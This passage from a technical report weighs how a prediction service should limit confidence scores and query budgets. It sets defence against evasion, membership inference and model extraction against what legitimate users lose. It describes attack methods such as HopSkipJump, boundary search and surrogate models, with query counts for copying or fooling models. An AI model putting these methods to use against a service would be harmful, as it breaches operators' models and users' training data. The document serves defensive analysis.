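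HopSkipJump, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues used for their search, is more efficient. It sends small random variations of a point on the boundary and compares those the model misclassifies with those it doesn't. The average difference between the two groups points across the boundary, so the attacker can estimate the direction of the gradient from yes/no answers.

In 2025, Li and colleagues measured how such a search improves with more queries. For one photograph, the smallest change found that fooled the model measured 0.65 on a normalised scale after 100 queries, 0.12 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 2,000. An attacker limited to 100 queries could therefore still have fooled the model, but the change would have been more than six times as large as after 2,000 queries, and people would have been more likely to notice it.

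Rounding or removing scores is a form of gradient masking, which hides the direction of attack without making the model more robust. The input (1, 0) is 0.67 from the boundary whether the service returns six decimals or none, so the change needed to fool the model is the same. Masking can also make a defence look better than it is, because a test that relies on estimated gradients will miss misleading inputs when the gradients appear to be zero.

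An attacker can find a misleading input without querying the service by using a surrogate model, then submit that input to the real one. Shi and colleagues call this a major obstacle to hiding gradients behind a label-only interface. In their survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that surrogate attacks can be almost as powerful as attacks with access to the model if the attacker knows enough about its training data or training process.

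Shi and colleagues designed a classifier to resist surrogate attacks. It combines many two-class models, each trained on a different secret grouping of the classes, and gives no answer when their combined output does not closely match any class. Under an unproven assumption, they showed that an attacker who sends all their queries in one batch gains little. The proof does not cover attacks that adapt over thousands of queries, such as Boundary Attack.

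A developer can make evasion itself harder through adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs with their correct labels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say this gives some robustness but not adequate protection. Methods with a mathematical guarantee require several orders of magnitude more computation for each prediction.

### Reducing what the model memorises

Membership inference works because a model behaves differently on its training records than on other records, and a developer can reduce that difference during training. Differentially private training, usually done with DP-SGD, limits how far any one record can move the model's parameters at each step and then adds random noise. It guarantees that including or leaving out a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε, where the parameter ε describes the strength of the guarantee.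 An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore be right at most about e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% when ε is 1 and 99.8% when ε is 6.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack is no better than guessing.

| Training | ε | Model accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 75.6% | 0.718 |
| Clipping without noise | infinite | 57.5% | 0.706 |
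| Clipping, noise level 0.2 | 1,523 | 58.1% | 0.538 |
| Clipping, noise level 0.5 | 43 | 48.2% | 0.515 |
| Clipping, noise level 1 | 6 | 37.7% | 0.502 |

Adding a little noise stopped most of the leak, but an ε of 1,523 provides practically no privacy guarantee, so a stronger attack might recover more. The model also lost over 17 percentage points of accuracy, almost all because of clipping.

The loss of model accuracy can be much smaller. On location data, Oksuz and colleagues found that private training with an ε of 20 reduced the attack's accuracy from 88.7% to 73.7%, while the model's accuracy fell by less than one point. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got the best balance of privacy and accuracy on images by starting with a model trained on other, non-private data and using private training only to adapt it.

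L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training, offers no formal guarantee but can improve the model. In the 2016 study of shopping records, a moderate penalty reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, but it also lowered the model's to 63%.

A model can become more accurate on new data and still leak more about its training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on shifted copies of each photograph, a common way to reduce overfitting. Accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, but an attacker who submitted the same shifted copies could identify training images more accurately than before. The researchers also found that unusual records were easier to identify than average ones, and that only differentially private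 training and strong L2 regularisation protected the unusual records.

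## What legitimate users lose and how to choose a limit

Score limits also affect honest users, who use confidence scores to decide which predictions to act on, and use aggregate scores to choose between models. They often lose little when a service rounds the scores, but can lose a great deal when it removes them.

### Sending doubtful predictions to a person

Many customers act automatically on confident predictions and send the rest to a person. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes how this is usually done with neural networks. The user sets a confidence threshold that the desired share of inputs will pass, then consults an expert about the others or leaves them unanswered.

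*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and returns a confidence score with its choice. On eight datasets, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers left out the least confident answers. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), Jev's most confident decisions about online posts were also consistently more accurate than its decisions as a whole. The scores of another model, Laya, were a less reliable guide to accuracy, so Laya's customers would lose less without them.

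*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the method to sentiment analysis, which classifies the opinions in a text. Leaving out a moderate share of doubtful predictions often improved accuracy on the rest. The results became unstable when the researchers left out a large share of a small or unbalanced dataset.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that changing the scores does not affect which answers a user selects, as long as higher scores always stay higher. Rounding nearly meets this condition, but it creates ties, which the user has to break at random.

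A calculation shows how much the ties matter. Suppose a fraud detection model labels 10,000 records as genuine or fraudulent and gets 90% right. Its scores are well calibrated, so predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that when the records are sorted from the most to the least confident prediction, the chance of error is t⁴/2, where t runs from 0 at the start of the list to 1 at the end.

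A bank can check at most 1,000 predictions, so it picks the ones with the lowest confidence scores. An insurer wants to accept only predictions that are at least 99% likely to be right, so it accepts every prediction whose displayed score could represent a likelihood of 99% or more.

| Score returned | Errors the bank finds | Predictions the insurer accepts | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
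| Exact | 410 | 3,760 | 8 |
| Whole percentage | 410 | 4,160 | 12 |
| One decimal (0.9, 1.0) | 400 | 5,620 | 56 |
| "High" or "low", divided at 90% | 260 | 6,690 | 134 |
| Label only | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Rounding scores to one decimal place hardly affects the bank, but without scores it can only check records at random and finds a quarter as many errors. Rounding affects the insurer more because a displayed 1.0 covers every score from 95% upwards.

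If the service reported only the label and whether the confidence was at least 99%, however, the insurer would accept the same 3,760 predictions as with exact scores. That response has four possible values (2 bits), compared with 11 (3.5 bits) for a score with one decimal place. Where the service sets the cutoff can therefore matter more than how many values it returns.

### Setting thresholds and combining models

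The right threshold depends on the customer's costs. If a check costs $2 and always finds the error, and an undetected error costs $200, the insurer should check whenever the chance of error is above 2/200, or 1%. A customer who loses only $20 from an error should check when the chance is above 10%, so one fixed threshold cannot suit both.

The service could let each customer choose one threshold, which it would store and allow them to change only occasionally. If customers could choose a new threshold for every query, an attacker could use binary search to find a score to within one percentage point in seven queries.

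Customers may also need to set their own threshold to correct a fault in the model. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev reported too many emotions in text, and the median of the best thresholds for 28 emotions was 0.86. A service that answered "yes" whenever the score was above 0.5 would have given customers no way to filter out the false reports.

Customers who combine several models lose information when a service limits its scores. Suppose one model gives a 97% probability that a claim is fraudulent and another gives a 96% probability that it is genuine. If their errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, a customer can add the log odds of fraud from each model, which gives 3.48 − 3.18 = 0.30, or a 57% chance of fraud. Whole percentages are precise enough for this calculation, but with one decimal place both models return 1.0 for opposite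 answers, and the customer can't tell which is more likely.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that information about each judge's reliability helped when combining verdicts from several language models acting as judges. It improved both the combined verdicts and the calibration of their confidence scores. But one badly chosen correction fitted its sample too closely and gave different scores the same value, so they no longer separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Very coarse rounding could erase this distinction in the same way.

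### Checking calibration and watching for drift

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* warns that a score can rank predictions usefully without being an accurate probability. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, one uncorrected method gave 87% of the items a confidence of at least 90%, but only 77.7% of those verdicts were right. A customer who accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 90% would have expected at most one error in ten but got more than two.

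A customer can check calibration by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. For Jev's choices, the average gap was 2.8 percentage points across 279,925 answers. But three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the average gap was 6.1 points when each of the 22 datasets counted equally. Good calibration overall therefore does not guarantee the same on a particular customer's data.

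Rounding to whole percentages barely interferes with this check. Among 1,000 predictions with a displayed score of 80%, the share that is correct has a standard error of 1.3 points, more than twice the largest possible rounding error. Wide bands interfere more. If 83% of the predictions in an "80 to 90%" band are correct, the model's scores might be accurate or overconfident, depending on whether the hidden scores average 83% or 88%.

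A customer who finds a calibration error can often correct it without the provider's help. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) applied simple corrections to a small language model's scores and reduced the average calibration gap to between 1.4 and 3.2 points. The correction does not raise the cost of each prediction. It requires labelled examples and a score to correct, so customers cannot use it when the service returns only labels.

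Customers can also use confidence scores to detect drift, a change in the inputs since training that may have made the model less accurate. In their guidance, Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers whether they could trace the cause of a sudden drop in confidence. A customer can look for such a drop in the average score. Rounding to whole percentages adds about 0.003 percentage points of error to the average of 10,000 varied scores, because the rounding errors mostly cancel. They don't cancel if nearly all the scores round to the same value. For example, if a model's typical score drops from 0.99 to 0.96, it rounds to 1.0 at one decimal place both before and after the drop.

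Without scores, the customer can still watch for a change in the mix of labels the service returns. Monitoring scores or labels doesn't catch every problem, because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, so customers also need some freshly labelled data.

Independent auditors can measure accuracy from labels alone if they have their own test records, but they need scores to check calibration. Query limits may be the bigger obstacle. If an auditor draws records at random and wants 1,000 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, the audit needs about 50,000 queries. Giving auditors the same query limit as ordinary customers could unintentionally prevent such an audit.

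### How many digits an accuracy score needs

An aggregate score is an estimate from a sample, so it's uncertain even when the service returns every digit. For a model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be 89.5% or 90.5%. The second decimal in 90.03% is therefore mostly noise as a measure of how the model will do on new data.

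Rounding adds its own error, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the rounding step. The table combines the two errors and shows the test set size that would give the same uncertainty without rounding.

| Rounding step | Typical error | Equivalent test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 points | 10,000 items |
| 0.1 points | 0.30 points | 9,900 items |
| 0.5 points | 0.33 points | 8,100 items |
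| 1 point | 0.42 points | 5,200 items |
| 2 points | 0.65 points | 2,100 items |

Rounding scores to whole percentages reduces their precision for an honest user about as much as discarding half the test set would. Someone choosing a product may not mind, because an error of 0.4 points rarely changes the decision. The loss matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a small change helped.

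The decimals are more useful for comparing two models on the same items, as the parameter-free Ladder does. If exactly one of the models is correct on 4% of the 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points, compared with 0.42 if the two scores are treated as independent. Some differences that look like noise in the separate scores are therefore real.

Suppose a service uses threshold release with a margin of one standard error, here 0.2 points. A new model that is really 0.1 points better than the previous best has a 31% chance of triggering a new score. A model that is only as good as the previous best has a 16% chance, so a new score is weak evidence of a gain this small. If the developer combines several changes into a gain of 0.4 points, and the models still differ on 4% of items, the chance rises to 84%. For a gain of 0.1 points to have the same chance, the service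 would need 160,000 test items.

This matters less in a contest. In the Kaggle replay, the Ladder barely changed the order of the leading teams. It matters more to a company that improves a mature product in many small steps, but that company can run the comparisons on its own holdout set, where it controls who sees the results.

### What the security guidance recommends

Published guidance consistently recommends that a service return no more than its users need. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, gives the broadest advice. Its July 2026 edition suggests withholding confidence scores or reducing their precision, and extends the same advice to class rankings, labels and other details about the model.

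HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, requires less precise outputs and less specific classes. A service could make its classes less specific by returning "dog" instead of the breed. This can reduce what an attacker learns from a label-only interface, but it is useless to a customer who needs the breed. The requirement applies when an organisation chooses HITRUST's AI security option and its system uses sensitive data or a confidential model design. Assessors check that the organisation has a policy and has reduced the outputs. The suggested tests don't include attacking the model to see whether the reduction works.

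In its guide, OWASP makes an exception where users need confidence scores, as in medical decision support or safety-critical decisions. Even there, it recommends giving the least information that serves the purpose, for instance by rounding the scores. It acknowledges that attackers can estimate hidden scores by varying an input, that label-only membership inference still works, and that hiding scores is a fragile defence against evasion if used alone. It tells operators to test how much protection they get.

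NIST (2025), in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is more sceptical about limiting access. To prevent model extraction, it mentions query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, but warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get round both. It does not mention rounding in that advice. It adds that differential privacy protects the training data but does not guarantee that the model can't be copied, so an operator who uses it still needs another defence against extraction.

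None of this guidance specifies how many digits to return. Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most legitimate callers do not need several decimal places, but they gave no data. The fraud example suggests that they were right about customers who only rank predictions or set moderate thresholds, but a customer whose threshold is 99.9% needs three decimal places, or a yes/no answer at that threshold.

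The agreement between these documents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because HITRUST cites OWASP and MITRE as sources for its requirement, and Marshall and colleagues base their advice to minimise detail in replies on the 2016 study by Tramèr and colleagues.

### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

Providers in the European Union cannot always withhold aggregate scores. Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring.

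The duty does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

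Article 15 doesn't specify how many digits to declare, and it doesn't require a confidence score with each prediction. Under this article, a provider could therefore declare an accuracy of 90% and still return only labels. An accuracy figure in the instructions also gives a poisoner little feedback, because the attacker needs a new score after every retraining.

However, the provider cannot keep an old figure after the model gets worse. Recital 74, part of the act's introductory text, urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. Threshold release can hide a decline from customers, so a declared figure should come from a new test of the current model.

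The same article requires protection against data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate to the risks. It does not prescribe a method, so a provider could include a score limit among its measures, but would still have to make the required disclosure.

### Query budgets and identity checks

OWASP suggests judging a rate limit by how long it would delay an attack. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute. That may be long enough for the operator to notice. The table applies the same limit to attacks from earlier sections.

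| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one record for membership, by Peng and colleagues' method | 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Copying Amazon's digit model from exact scores | 650 | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| Testing one image for membership by boundary search | 2,500 | 42 hours | 25 minutes |
| OWASP's example | 10,000 | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| Copying Amazon's digit model from labels | 65,000 | 45 days | 11 hours |

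Removing the scores lengthens an attack on the digit model from one night to a month and a half, but an attacker with 100 accounts can still finish overnight. A budget therefore has to apply to each person or organisation rather than each account. OWASP recommends making new accounts harder to obtain, for example through identity checks, and also suggests capping total use across all users. A total cap limits attackers who cooperate, but one of them could use it up and lock out honest customers.

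A rate limit of one query a minute would also burden many businesses. A shop with 50,000 product photographs would wait 35 days for its labels. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. Under that scheme, the shop could send its photographs in one day but would have little of its quota left for the rest of the year. An attacker with the same quota could still complete most of the attacks in the table. OWASP accepts that a rate limit may be impossible for some services, such as emergency dispatch or network traffic monitoring.

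Operators can also check each customer's recent traffic for long series of nearly identical inputs, which attackers often send in evasion and model inversion attacks, sometimes with steadily rising confidence. This check can include inputs that the customer has mixed with unrelated requests. Researchers and software testers produce similar patterns, so an automatic block would sometimes stop legitimate work.

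A query budget should cover the whole time a model is in use. An attacker can save the answers, so a budget that resets each day only spreads the attack over more days.

### Working out a limit for one service

An operator can choose a limit in five steps:

1. Identify the decision that each returned number helps a user make.
2. Return the coarsest value that supports this decision.
3. Set a query budget for each person or organisation.
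4. Keep exact scores for internal monitoring, and give them to outsiders only after checking who they are and why they need them.
5. Test the limit against an adaptive attacker.

Suppose a company sells insurers access to a logistic regression model that uses 100 features to estimate the probability that a claim is genuine. The insurers pay a claim automatically if that probability is at least 99%, and otherwise ask a person to check it. They need only one of two answers from the model, "pay" or "check".

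If the service returns exact scores, an attacker could copy the model's 101 parameters in 101 queries. If it returns only "pay" or "check", the attacker has to search for points where the answer changes. Finding 100 such points to three decimal places takes about 1,000 queries, because each point requires halving the search range ten times. The copy would make the same decisions as the original, apart from small errors, but would not reveal the original's exact confidence scores.

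A third answer for claims between 90% and 99% would also reveal the size of the weights. In the formula for logistic regression, a score of 90% corresponds to z = 2.20 and a score of 99% to z = 4.60. The attacker could use the distance between the two boundaries to calculate how fast z changes, and therefore how large the weights are. The company should add the extra band only if insurers would treat claims in that band differently.

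A budget below 1,000 queries would stop this search, but an insurer with 500 claims a month would use it up in two months. If the company keeps each model for six months, that insurer needs 3,000 queries, and any budget that large would also allow the search. The company could watch for claims that differ only slightly from one another, and forbid copying in its contracts. It could also replace the model more often, although an old copy would remain nearly as useful if the new model had similar weights.

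The company should keep the exact scores in its own records so it can detect drift and investigate complaints. An auditor who needs exact scores for 5,000 claims would receive far more than enough information to copy the model, so the company has to rely on the auditor's contract and security. OWASP notes that attackers can also take over an authorised user's account, so the auditor's access to exact scores should end when the audit does.

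Finally, the company tells a tester exactly how the limit works and compares how well the tester can attack the model with exact scores, with limited answers and with no queries. The first two tests should use the same number of queries. If the tester does almost as well with limited answers as with exact scores, the limit isn't protecting the model. If the tester does equally well using a surrogate model and no queries, neither score limits nor query budgets will stop that attack.

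The test should include attacks that ignore scores, which MemGuard left out. At the same time, the company should measure the effect on customers by counting how many claims need a manual check and how many errors get through. If a finer score would save customers many checks and help the tester very little, the company should return it.
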